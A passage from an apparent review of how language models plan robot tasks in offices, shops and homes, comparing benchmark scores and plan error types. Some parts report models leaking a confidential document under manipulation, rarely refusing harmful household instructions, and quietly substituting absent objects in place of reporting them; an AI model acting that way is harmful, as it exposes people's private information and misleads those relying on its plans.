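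But the models had no clear instruction to wait. The request was to deliver the butter and head back to charge, and the robot's general instructions were to bother people with questions only when necessary. One of the three human operators failed this task too. The test therefore measures both whether a model can plan and whether it guesses an unstated expectation.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably plan better. Anthropic reported in 2026 that recent models had made real gains in the high-level control of humanoid and four-legged robots. A chat model with no robotics training could sometimes pick up a plate from a counter and set it on a stove. These tasks differ from office errands, but the gains suggest that 40 per cent may understate what current models can do.

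### Shops

There is less evidence about shopping tasks. In *Sari Sandbox*, Gajo, Merales and colleagues (2025) built a simulated convenience store with 250 grocery products, three layouts and a self-checkout counter. Its set of tasks, SariBench, has three levels of difficulty. An easy task is to find and pick up a box of cereal. An average task adds scanning the product at the checkout. A difficult task might be to find which of two biscuits has less sugar and scan it.

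Volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets did tasks at all three levels. The agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted only the easy ones. It failed if it got lost or took longer than 45 minutes.

| Store layout (easy tasks) | Agent: success | People: success | Agent: average time | People: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | 69% | 89% | 780 s | 47 s |
| Layout 2 | 45% | 100% | 660 s | 73 s |
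| Layout 3 | 33% | 93% | 420 s | 61 s |

These figures show that the agent shopped slowly and unreliably, but they are weak evidence of how well it planned at a high level. In the notation of the office example, the plan for an easy task has two steps: Navigation Cereal and PickupObject Cereal. The agent also had a text file that listed the products on each shelf and gave directions from the starting point. Most of the remaining work was moving through the store in small steps, turning 2.5 degrees at a time, recognising the product and grasping it. Gajo and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the model's reasoning, but they didn't score its plans separately from its movements. They describe the results as a demonstration that the tasks can be solved, not as an optimised benchmark.

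The difficult tasks would test planning better, and people completed all the ones they were given. To compare two biscuits, the shopper has to pick up both, read the labels and take the right one to the scanner. A static plan can't name the right biscuit because it is written before anyone reads the labels. It would need a condition, such as "scan the one with less sugar", which a plain list of action-object pairs can't express.

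Other retail tests are less relevant. RoboBenchMart tests the control policies that move a robot, not plans written by a language model, and the FoMER benchmark includes supermarket scenes as part of a broader test of reasoning about robots. In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer supermarket simulator, the model sets prices, orders stock and chooses suppliers. Only a few of the seven models kept the store going for the full 180 days, and even the best runs did far worse than a comparison policy with privileged information. *RetailBench* tests whether models make consistent decisions over a long period, not whether they can find a product and take it to the checkout.

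*Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026) describes WebShop as a simulated online store where the agent looks through search results and product pages. The WebShop prompt in *InstructRAG* (2025) allows the agent only to search and click.

### How offices and shops differ from homes

A household task can often be done with any clean plate, but a shop contains many products that differ only in flavour, brand or size. The store built by Gajo and colleagues has 59 canned products, 50 kinds of biscuit and 23 sodas, so an object list that just says "Biscuit" doesn't identify which product to pick. Scoring also needs stricter name matching, because Jansen's permissive rule would match "chocolate biscuit" with "strawberry biscuit" and give full marks to a plan that bought the wrong one.

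In the simulated store, a product's name doesn't include its expiry date, which is random and appears only when the shopper picks the product up. A planner that has to buy the freshest carton of juice therefore needs an action for inspecting products, which the eight household actions don't include.

Larger environments cause a related problem. The example office task mentions one printer, but the floor that Rana and colleagues used has two printing zones, and a document could be in either. If the object list covers only what the robot can currently see, the plan has to start with a search. If the list covers the whole floor, it has to include each object's location, because "Printer" alone no longer identifies a destination. Current models can take in far more than 6,731 tokens, so the length of such a list is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023, but the planner still has to pick out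 the right printer.

Many things in an office belong to someone. One of SayPlan's tasks is to bring the user an apple from Peter and a Pepsi from Tobi, and another is to hide one of Peter's valuables. The map shows where Peter's things are but not whether he has agreed to let anyone take them, and neither the correctness score nor the executability score depends on his permission.

The same applies to information. Sharrock and colleagues let the robot's battery run low, made the model believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on an open laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, possibly without recognising that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused but told the user exactly where the laptop was. A list of visible objects would not distinguish this laptop from other equipment.

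Household actions don't cover payment, which is their clearest gap for shopping tasks. To buy a bottle of soda, a planner with the eight household actions can write Navigation Shelf, PickupObject Soda, Navigation Scanner, PutObject Scanner, but it can't scan the bottle or pay for it. In the simulated store, the shopper has to turn the barcode towards the scanner and press a button on a touchscreen, so a shopping test would need actions for both. It would also need to make payment a precondition for leaving. Otherwise, a grader that checked only physical preconditions would accept carrying the soda straight to the exit as an executable plan.

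Offices have similar rules, and a few of SayPlan's instructions include them. In one, the robot must serve water in a meeting room, with a limit of one bottle per person. In another, it may use snacks and drinks only from the supplies room. Giving somebody a second bottle is physically possible, so a simulator that checks only whether each action is possible would accept it. The grader has to check the limit separately, and the planner can follow it only if it is in the prompt or is common enough for the model to have learned it.

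## How well do models plan in the larger household benchmarks?

Household benchmarks give the planner much the same job as the office and shop studies, turning an instruction into a list of actions on objects, but they have many more tasks. Most of the office and shop studies had about a hundred tasks or fewer, while ALFRED has 4,703 tasks of seven types in 207 simulated environments. ALFRED is therefore the best benchmark for estimating how often a language model's plan is right.

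Some of the benchmarks report exact match, others report task success, and one also reports executability, so a score of 40 per cent on one measure isn't comparable to 40 per cent on another.

### Matching the plan and finishing the task

Song and colleagues measured exact match and task success on the same ALFRED tasks. GPT-3 wrote the plans, and an existing system called HLSM supplied the object detector and the low-level controller. These are the results for rooms that were absent from the training data:

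| Instructions | Planning | Exact match | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | Static | 28.67% | 11.10% |
| Goal only | Replanning | 33.81–55.85% | 12.92% |
| Goal and step-by-step | Static | 43.24% | 14.26% |
| Goal and step-by-step | Replanning | 46.59–68.31% | 15.36% |

Success is much lower than exact match because the controller also fails. It may bump into a wall, or fail to find the object or pick it up. Even if every completed task in the first row had a matching plan, the agent finished at most 39 per cent (11.10 divided by 28.67) of the tasks where GPT-3's plan matched the reference.

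Because of the controller, task success rates also understate improvements in planning. Step-by-step instructions raised exact match for static plans by 14.6 percentage points but task success by only 3.2.

These scores were respectable at the time because GPT-3 had only 100 solved examples to draw on. HLSM's own planner, trained on the full training set, completed 18.28 per cent of the tasks when given only the goal. When Song and colleagues retrained it on the same 100 examples, it completed none, even with step-by-step instructions.

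### Taking the controller out of the score

One remedy is to keep task success as the measure but make the controller nearly perfect. *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) does this by having the simulator carry out whole skills, such as "find an apple". The agent has the location of every object, so it doesn't have to search. A program then checks whether the final scene meets the task's goal conditions. By this standard, plan A from the office example would pass and plan B would fail.

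The ALFRED part of the test had 208 tasks and 214 skills. It left out tasks that involve two objects of the same kind, because the planner couldn't tell them apart. At each step, the model could choose only from these skills. GPT-3 did best of the models tested this way, with a success rate of 21.36 per cent. GPT-J, a much smaller model, succeeded only at moving one object from one place to another.

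GPT-4 scored 40.38 per cent, but under different conditions. Choi and colleagues couldn't restrict GPT-4's choices through OpenAI's interface, so they listed the skills in the prompt and had it write the whole plan at once. This format is close to that of the office task, and the GPT-4 score is a better guide than the GPT-3 score to what static planning could achieve at the time.

GPT-3 did better than GPT-4 on a second set of tasks, reversing the earlier order. These tasks run in the VirtualHome simulator and involve several objects. One example is putting an apple, a pancake and a cupcake in the fridge. On average, GPT-3 completed 40.82 per cent of the subgoals and GPT-4 completed 34.17 per cent. The two models also had different prompts, so neither result is a clean comparison of their planning.

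### Exact match on short plans

Korchemnyi and colleagues scored only the plans, not task success, because a perfect plan can still fail if the robot drops something. They generated household instructions from templates and gave small open models 200 tasks of each type, with five solved examples in the prompt. Each cell in the table gives exact match first and the LCS score second.

| Model | Pick up one object | Move one object | Move two objects |
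|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 0.91 | 0.23 / 0.79 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.91 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.34 / 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.59 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.10 / 0.25 |

On the two-object tasks, LLaMA 2 and Mistral differ much more on the first score (0.23 and 0.74) than on the second (0.79 and 0.91). Many of the errors were in the objects or places, not the actions. Vicuna chose the right actions in all 200 of its plans for picking up an object, so the 21 per cent that didn't match must have named the wrong object or place.

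On the ALFRED tasks, HELP with its object lookup reached an exact match of 0.64, while two earlier planning methods, InnerMonologue and ProgPrompt, reached 0.15 and 0.12 with the same language model. The 0.64 is not directly comparable with GPT-3's 28.67 per cent because the two tests use different actions. HELP has a single action for heating an object, HeatObject, which gives the planner far fewer chances to make a mistake than listing each step would. In the examples that Choi and colleagues wrote for their own ALFRED prompt, heating a plate takes nine steps after the agent has reached the microwave, including opening and closing the door and switching the microwave on and off.

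Korchemnyi and colleagues also ran HELP on a real robot in a mock apartment, where it completed 12 of 15 tasks. The failures included cases where the robot couldn't find an object, failed to grasp it or dropped it. The researchers had wanted to keep such problems out of the planning score.

### High-level and low-level actions

*EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 19 models choose high-level actions, such as "find an apple", with how well they control the movement itself. The models received camera images as well as text. In the two high-level environments, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, they chose from a list of skills, got a message when an action failed, and could then replan. In the two low-level environments, they steered a robot in small movements or set the position and angle of a gripper.

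| Environment | Level | Best model | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | High | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% |
| EB-Habitat | High | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0% |
| EB-Navigation | Low | GPT-4o | 57.7% |
| EB-Manipulation | Low | GPT-4o | 28.9% |

Removing the images made almost no difference to the high-level tasks. GPT-4o scored 56.3 per cent on EB-ALFRED with images and 58.0 per cent without them, while its navigation score fell from 57.7 to 17.4 per cent without images. This gives some support for testing high-level planning with text alone, as the office task does. But the text in EB-ALFRED gives the model a lot of information, including a list of actions that already names the objects and error messages that help it recover from wrong guesses.

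There were also some tasks that no model solved, which the averages don't show. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *EmbodiedBench* page lists results by task for 11 models, and none of them solved "Put a pan with an apple in it in the fridge". Gemini 1.5 Pro planned to pick up the pan and then the apple, but the agent can hold only one thing at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plan to put the apple in the pan first seems right, but it also failed.

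### Whole plans and single steps

All the models in Yang and colleagues' test could react to what happened, but the office task requires the whole plan in advance. In *VESTABENCH*, Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader (2025) measured how planning in advance affects performance. In one condition, the model wrote the complete plan and the simulator ran it. In the other, the model saw the result of each action before choosing the next. The benchmark had 100 tasks in VirtualHome and 50 from BEHAVIOR-100, another collection of household activities. The BEHAVIOR-100 tasks ran in a simulator taken from *Embodied Agent Interface*.

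| Model | Tasks | Whole plan: executable | Whole plan: success | Step by step: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | VirtualHome | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | VirtualHome | 13% | 10% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | VirtualHome | 11% | 9% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | BEHAVIOR | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | BEHAVIOR | 42% | 32% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | BEHAVIOR | 32% | 22% | 34% |

Among GPT-4.1's complete plans that could run, 23 of 24 worked in VirtualHome and all 25 worked in BEHAVIOR. Most of its failures were plans with at least one step that the simulator couldn't carry out. GPT-4 had the same problem with SayPlan's long office errands when no simulator checked its drafts.

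Part of the gap arises because an impossible action wastes only one step in the step-by-step condition but makes a complete plan fail. The model may do better step by step just because it has a chance to correct itself, so the gap doesn't show that it knows more about the task when it plans that way.

The VirtualHome scores are also low because 30 of the 100 instructions are harmful, such as heating minced meat in a toaster, and the models refused only one or two of them. Refusing is the correct response to these, but it has little to do with planning.

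Sadhu and colleagues checked separately whether the agent had left the home in a safe state, for example with the toaster switched off. GPT-4.1, working step by step in VirtualHome, completed 47 tasks but left the home unsafe in 18 of them, which a grader that checked only the main goal would still have passed.

### Chores with many goals

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongAct, a benchmark of 300 household chores such as tidying a study or getting a kitchen ready. Each chore has nine goals on average, and people usually need more than 500 steps to finish one. In one chore, the agent has to put a laptop and a mug of writing utensils on the bedroom desk, bring a cup of coffee and turn on the lamp. The instruction describes the result but not the steps, and the agent is scored against a checklist of where each object should be and in what state.

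| Planner | Checklist items completed | Chores fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B on its own | 6.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B in HoloMind | 51.2% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 in HoloMind | 59.0% | 16.0% |
| Human tester | 92.9% | 66.7% |

HoloMind is the researchers' own agent. It splits a chore into goals, works out which must come first, and records where it has seen objects. A "critic" checks progress and triggers a new plan when something goes wrong. The critic and the high-level planner are both important. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 29.2 per cent of the checklist items without the critic and 32.6 per cent without the high-level planner.

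The 59 per cent is therefore a score for GPT-5 and HoloMind together. There is no figure for GPT-5 alone, but the gap between the two Qwen rows suggests it would be considerably lower. The full-completion rate is a strict measure, as even the human tester missed something in a third of the chores.

In LongAct, the agent explores, fails and replans over some 2,000 steps, compared with six in the office plan. A low score may therefore come from poor memory or execution as well as from a bad plan.

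### Results from 2026

The scores of GPT-3, GPT-4 and the early LLaMA models are now of historical interest. Newer models do much better on ALFWorld, a text version of ALFRED in which the agent reads about a room and types commands. In *EmbodiSkill* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash completed 82.1 per cent of 134 ALFWorld tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 70.9 per cent, without any special system around them. GPT-5.2's success rate ranged from 53 to 88 per cent across task types.

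Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a still newer model, has lower scores. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports results of 15 per cent on 20 ALFRED tasks, 45 per cent on 20 ALFWorld tasks and 71.4 per cent on 21 VirtualHome tasks. These household samples are small. The ALFRED score represents three tasks out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent.

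Small samples don't fully explain these results. Claude Opus 5.5's ALFWorld score is too far below Gemini 3 Flash's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, scored 64 per cent on EB-ALFRED. Claude Opus 5.5 is very unlikely to be a worse planner than either. More likely, the tasks, the step limits or the information given to the model differed, so a model's "ALFRED score" is nearly meaningless without a description of the set-up.

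Other 2026 results are closer to the high end. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), which uses AI agents to build new tests, reports success rates of 83.2 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 77.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 on interactive tasks. People did better than both models. Small models did much worse, with 20.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano and 5.0 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These are all task success rates, so they don't replace the exact-match scores of GPT-3 or HELP.

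Scores fall again when the model has to control the robot as well as plan. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 456 hard robot tasks, some of them household chores such as carrying in groceries. The agents could move the robot directly, write a program to control it or train a controller. GPT-6 Astra completed 33.6 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 25.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon completed 24.1 per cent. The set leaves out tasks that a smaller model had already solved, so these rates are lower than they would be on ordinary chores.

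On the 391 tasks that Wang and colleagues ran under two sets of conditions, GPT-6 Astra solved 30 per cent with only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, no restarts. It solved 77 per cent with complete information about the simulated scene and unlimited restarts. An office prompt with a complete, correct object list gives the planner part of that advantage.

### What raises a score

The choice of model has one of the largest effects on success. On EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o scored 56.3 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 24.0 per cent. In the open InternVL 2.5 family, success rose from 2.0 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 37.7 per cent at 78 billion.

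Training can make up for a model's smaller size, but only on tasks like those it was trained on. Choi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on ALFRED, and its success rate there rose from 13.66 to 60.08 per cent, well above GPT-4's. On the VirtualHome tasks, however, training on ALFRED reduced the planner's score from 32.22 to 10.38 per cent. A planner trained on household data might therefore do no better in an office than one without that training, and possibly worse.

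Adding solved examples to the prompt improves plans with fewer resources. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64 and 72 per cent on the basic EB-ALFRED tasks with ten examples, but around 40 per cent with none. The choice of examples also matters. When Choi and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model different random sets of 12 examples, its success rate varied from 9.62 to 17.79 per cent. On the VirtualHome tasks, an older LLaMA model scored 43.25 per cent when given examples similar to the new instruction, higher than GPT-3 with random examples. Song and colleagues had found a similar benefit from retrieval.

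How much an object list helps depends on the mistakes the planner would make without it. Song and colleagues raised the probability of words for objects in the scene, and exact match rose from 38.10 to 40.59 per cent in a check on their 100 examples. HELP's object lookup, which nearly doubled exact match on ALFRED, had more mistakes to correct because grading required exact object names. Even a complete list doesn't guarantee good plans. SayCan had the true objects for every ALFRED scene, but its exact match with step-by-step instructions was 37.57 per cent, below the 43.24 per cent of GPT-3's static plans.

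Feedback usually helps, though the size of the gain varies. Without messages from the environment, GPT-4o's success on the basic EB-ALFRED tasks fell by 10 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8. When Choi and colleagues added error messages and replanning examples to the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 went from 45 to 50 successes out of 208, but the 13-billion-parameter version dropped from 44 to 37, perhaps because it couldn't interpret the longer prompt. Sadhu and colleagues let GPT-4.1 review a failed attempt and try again, which raised its success from 78 to 92 per cent on BEHAVIOR but only from 58 to 60 per cent in VirtualHome. Memory can also help. In *BrainMem* (2026), a planner with an evolving memory scored 75.3 per cent on EB-ALFRED with Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 62.3 per cent for the model alone.

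Models score lower on longer tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 96 per cent of the basic tasks in EB-Habitat and 58 per cent of the long ones. In Korchemnyi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 could write plans of up to 12 steps, but its exact match fell to 39 per cent at 16 steps, partly because it invented object names. With models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, HELP, which splits the instruction into short subtasks before planning each one, lost only a little accuracy over the same range. The office reference plan has only six steps, so length alone is unlikely to make a current model fail.

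## Which mistakes make a plan fail?

One bad step can make even a six-step plan fail. A parser can find some mistakes in the text if it has the allowed actions and visible objects. Others appear only when the agent tries the step, and a simulator can find these if it also has the preconditions and effects of every action. Still others show only in the state of the room afterwards, and finding them takes a description of the required final state.

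The table shows the office reference plan with one change at a time. The unchanged plan is Navigation Printer, PickupObject Report, Navigation Drawer, OpenObject Drawer, PutObject Drawer, CloseObject Drawer.

| Error | Change to the plan | Where execution stops | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | Step 2 is "PickupObject", with no object | Step 2 | Parser |
| Invented action | Step 2 is "CollectObject Report" | Step 2 | Parser with the allowed actions |
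| Absent object | "Cabinet" replaces "Drawer" throughout | Step 3, Navigation Cabinet | Parser with the visible objects |
| Unsuitable object | Step 4 is "OpenObject Desk" | Step 4 | Simulator: the desk doesn't open |
| Missing step | The plan has no "OpenObject Drawer" | Step 4, PutObject Drawer | Simulator: the drawer is shut |
| Wrong order | "CloseObject Drawer" comes before "PutObject Drawer" | Step 6, PutObject Drawer | Simulator: the drawer is shut again |
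| Needless step | "OpenObject Drawer" appears twice in a row | Step 5, if the simulator rejects it | Simulator: the drawer is already open |
| Wrong object | Steps 1 and 2 fetch the stapler | Nowhere | Goal check: the report is not in the drawer |

If the parser reads the whole plan before the agent moves, it can reject the first three plans. The stapler plan is the hardest to catch because every step works, so the agent closes the drawer with the stapler inside and reports no problem.

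### How a program labels the failing step

The most detailed error counts come from *Embodied Agent Interface*, in which Li and colleagues sorted failed plans automatically. Their program first looks for grammar errors: text that it can't parse, names outside the permitted vocabulary ("hallucinations"), and actions with the wrong number of objects. If the plan passes, the simulator runs it, and the program puts these questions to each action in order:

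1. Does the object allow this action at all? If not, the plan has an *affordance error*, as with "OpenObject Desk".
2. Is the intended effect already true? If so, this is an *additional step*.
3. Do the preconditions hold now? If so, there is no error.
4. Did the missing precondition hold at any earlier point? If it never did, the plan has a *missing step*. If it did, the plan has the *wrong order*.

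Because of the fourth question, "wrong order" excludes some errors that most people would call ordering mistakes. Suppose a model swaps two steps of the office plan, so that "PutObject Drawer" comes just before "OpenObject Drawer". When the agent tries to put the report away, the drawer has never been open, so the program records a missing step, even though that step is on the next line.

The program's error labels describe what was wrong with the scene when the plan stopped, which is not always what was wrong with the plan. Suppose the agent picks up the stapler on its way to the printer and then can't pick up the report because its hand is full. The program labels this a wrong-order error because the hand was empty at the start, although the real mistake was picking up the stapler.

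Execution stops at the first action that fails, so any later mistakes in the plan are not observed. If a planner learns to avoid early errors, its rate of later errors may rise simply because more of its plans reach the later steps.

### Error rates in two simulators

Li and colleagues tested 18 models on 338 instructions in VirtualHome, where the recorded solutions average 8.8 steps, and 100 in BEHAVIOR, where they average 14.6. They split the planner's job into four tasks so that a failure in one doesn't affect the score for another.

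| Task | What the model must produce | Best score, VirtualHome | Best score, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | A formal goal from an English instruction | 42.7% (o1-preview) | 82.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Subgoal decomposition | The intermediate states on the way to the goal | 89.4% (o1-preview) | 57.0% (o1-preview) |
| Action sequencing | The list of actions that reaches the goal | 78.4% (Mistral Large) | 81.0% (o1-preview) |
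| Transition modelling | The preconditions and effects of each action | 91.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 89.0% (o1-preview) |

The goal interpretation score is an F1 against the correct goal conditions. For subgoals, a search program looks for actions that connect the states, and the score is the share of tasks that reach the goal. The transition modelling score here is how often a conventional planning program could find a plan using the model's definitions.

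Action sequencing is closest to the office task. The model receives the starting state, the relevant objects and the exact goal conditions. The next table shows the percentage of plans with each error, first for VirtualHome and then for BEHAVIOR.

| | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable text | 6.6 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1.0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
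| Invented name | 11.5 / 0 | 2.0 / 0 | 2.0 / 1 | 1.3 / 0 | 2.0 / 0 | 14.1 / 2 |
| Wrong number of objects | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 0.7 / 0 | 0.7 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 8.2 / 0 |
| Affordance error | 0.3 / 2 | 1.6 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0.7 / 6 | 0 / 3 |
| Additional step | 2.0 / 3 | 1.3 / 2 | 2.3 / 0 | 3.0 / 2 | 3.9 / 7 | 6.2 / 6 |
| Missing step | 12.1 / 6 | 14.4 / 25 | 15.1 / 36 | 14.1 / 39 | 12.5 / 35 | 9.2 / 38 |
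| Wrong order | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 5 | 0.3 / 9 | 0.3 / 6 | 0 / 8 | 2.0 / 15 |
| Executable | 72.5 / 91 | 81.3 / 69 | 81.3 / 53 | 83.6 / 54 | 84.6 / 50 | 66.6 / 42 |
| Task success | 65.2 / 81 | 76.7 / 60 | 71.5 / 47 | 76.7 / 42 | 78.4 / 33 | 59.0 / 34 |

Missing steps are the most common error in every column except Llama's in VirtualHome, where invented names are more common. In BEHAVIOR, missing steps account for most of the plans that can't run. The labelling rule may count some of what we would ordinarily call ordering mistakes as missing steps, but in both cases the agent tried an action before the conditions for it were met.

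Additional steps seem to have seldom made a plan fail. For most of these models, the executable share and the other error rates add up to about 100 per cent without counting additional steps, so a plan with an additional step could still count as executable. Additional steps were much more common in subgoal decomposition, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet included them in 24.6 per cent of its VirtualHome answers. The models often planned for goals that were already true at the start.

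The difference between the last two rows is the share of plans that ran but didn't achieve the goal. For Mistral Large in BEHAVIOR, that was 17 plans out of 100. Li and colleagues found that some such plans omitted an action the goal required, such as switching on a laptop. Others used the wrong action, such as placing a sheet of plywood next to the floor instead of on it.

The office task is harder in one respect, because the model has to work out the goal from an English sentence. When GPT-4o had to do this in BEHAVIOR before planning, its task success fell from 47 to 42 per cent, while the share of executable plans rose from 53 to 55 per cent. Misreading the instruction therefore tends to produce plans that run but do the wrong thing. One common misreading was to treat an intermediate state as part of the goal. For a task about having a drink, GPT-4o listed an open freezer among the final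 conditions. The equivalent mistake in the office task would be to leave the drawer open because the job involved opening it.

### Why steps go missing

Li and colleagues propose *reporting bias* as one explanation. People rarely mention what everybody takes for granted, so text about everyday tasks leaves out many of the steps. In a meal-serving task, all the models put the chicken directly on the table, because people say "put the chicken on the table" without mentioning the plate. The unopened drawer in plan B fits the same pattern.

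The transition modelling results support this explanation. When models had to write out the preconditions for grabbing an object in VirtualHome, few included the condition that the object must not be inside a closed container. Another test replaced one correct action definition with a model's version and checked whether a planning program could still solve the task. When the replaced definition was for plugging something in, the program could solve only 9 per cent of the tasks about object states. Most models' definitions covered devices with a plug but left out devices with a switch, which VirtualHome also allows.

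But stating a precondition in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model's plan will satisfy it. The BEHAVIOR prompt told the models that a container can't be closed when the robot places something inside it, yet in subgoal decomposition their plans still failed to account for closed containers. Li and colleagues suggest that some errors, such as opening a cabinet the model has already opened, come from losing track of the scene. They did not test this directly, and we can't tell from a plan alone whether the model lost track of the cabinet's state or never tracked it.

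Actions with more preconditions fail more often. In BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o succeeded every time it tried to open something but failed both times it tried to slice something. The office task needs no tools, but to slice food the agent has to be holding a knife, and to remove a stain it needs a cloth or brush that it has already soaked in a running sink.

Whether a mistake makes a plan fail also depends on how strict the simulator is. VirtualHome lets an agent wash something without holding a cleaning tool, while BEHAVIOR requires one. A plan that omits picking up the tool therefore fails only in BEHAVIOR, which explains some of the gap in missing steps between the two. An office simulator that didn't track whether drawers are open would accept plan B.

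### Missing arguments, broken order and free text

Malformed output is rare only with some models and prompts. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning for General Purpose Service Robots*, Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara (2026) gave models 100 commands from a generator for RoboCup@Home, a competition for domestic robots. The usual approach puts the functions, the locations and the rules for every type of task in one long prompt. The plans that failed with this prompt did so in three recurring ways.

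The first mistake was a missing argument, such as a pick-up function that doesn't name the object. The second was a broken ordering rule. The third was collapse into free text, in which the model starts with proper function calls and then switches to ordinary sentences. In the office task, a collapsed plan might have three good steps followed by "Now the robot should open the drawer and place the report inside." A person can understand that sentence, but a parser can't read it as a function call, so the robot stops at the drawer, still holding the report.

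Sim and colleagues illustrate the broken order with the command "Take the cola on the table and pass it to me." The model sent the robot to the table, detected the cola, grasped it and passed it, without first returning to the person. The robot can open its hand anywhere, so the plan runs to the end and leaves the cola at the table. This error would usually be called a missing step rather than a wrong order, so rates of "ordering errors" from different studies are hard to compare.

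To address this, the researchers split the work into two stages. The first prompt assigns the command to one of 28 categories, and the second, which contains the rules for only that category, generates the actions one at a time. The second prompt averages 992 tokens, compared with 1,802 for the single prompt. The success rate rose from 7 to 33 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, from 17 to 54 per cent for Cogito-14B, and from 81 to 88 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both 14-billion-parameter models ran on a laptop.

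Sim and colleagues suggest that small models overlook rules in the middle of a long prompt. Cogito's plans grew from an average of 6.1 steps to 10.9, which fits the idea that the single prompt made the model stop early.

But the gains are an upper bound, because the researchers supplied the correct category instead of using the first stage's prediction. The category also adds a lot of guidance to the second prompt. For a fetching task, that prompt outlines the whole plan: go to the object, detect it, grasp it, return, pass it. The model mainly has to fill in the names, so the result measures its ability to follow an outline more than its ability to work out a plan. Giving the model a similar outline for "put X in Y" in an office test would probably also reduce missing steps.

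### Objects that are not there

Invented names are rare for most of the stronger models in Li and colleagues' study, but the scenes in that study contained everything the tasks required. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) changed the same kind of prompt so that the instruction and the scene no longer matched, and tested 12 models on 2,574 altered prompts from VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The models wrote formal goals, such as "the book is on the shelf", rather than action lists. The results are also relevant to plans, because a planner that accepts a goal about an absent shelf will write steps for that shelf.

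There were four alterations. The researchers added an absent object to the instruction, removed objects that the task required, replaced object names in the scene with synonyms, or swapped the scene for an unrelated one that had none of the required objects. They then counted how many of the absent objects (or, for synonyms, the old names) appeared in the model's answer:

share named = absent objects that the answer names / absent objects checked.

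The table gives this share for VirtualHome.

| Model | Extra object in the instruction | Required objects removed | Objects renamed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.5% | 36.6% | 27.4% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 31.1% | 27.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 45.5% | 36.6% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 50.9% | 7.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.1% |

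The larger models had little trouble with an extra object that the task didn't need, but did much worse when the task required an object that was absent from the scene. When the scene contained nothing the task needed, GPT-4o named 60.9 per cent of the absent objects in VirtualHome and 9.9 per cent in BEHAVIOR. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions. Those in BEHAVIOR describe specific movements of specific objects, while those in VirtualHome are more abstract ("write an email") and leave the model to fill in what the task involves.

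Not every object counted here would make a plan fail. In one example, the researchers added a warning not to bump into the printer, in a room without a printer. The model wrote a goal of not touching the printer. The printer counts as an invented object, but the robot would meet that goal whatever it did. The renamed objects are a different problem, because the right object is present and only its name is wrong. If the office list had "Copier" and the model wrote "Navigation Printer", a lookup module like the one in HELP could repair the step. The same module could do harm if the drawer were absent, because the closest available name might be "Desk", and the robot would leave the report there.

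Some models make that kind of substitution on their own. When the instruction was to turn on a washing machine in a scene with only a bathroom and a shower, one model's goal was to turn on the shower. Another model output a note that there was no cat to pick up and substituted a pair of trousers. Both answers pass the check because they contain no invented objects, and a robot could carry them out. The sensible response is to return no plan or to say what is missing, and Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes did so explicitly.

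Chakraborty and colleagues propose several causes. Models may associate objects that often occur together in text, and so include a washing machine in a plan for washing clothes even when the scene has none. Varied wording is useful in ordinary conversation, which would explain why models swap "pail" and "bucket". Models also seem to have a strong tendency to complete whatever task they receive.

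### What an object list can fix

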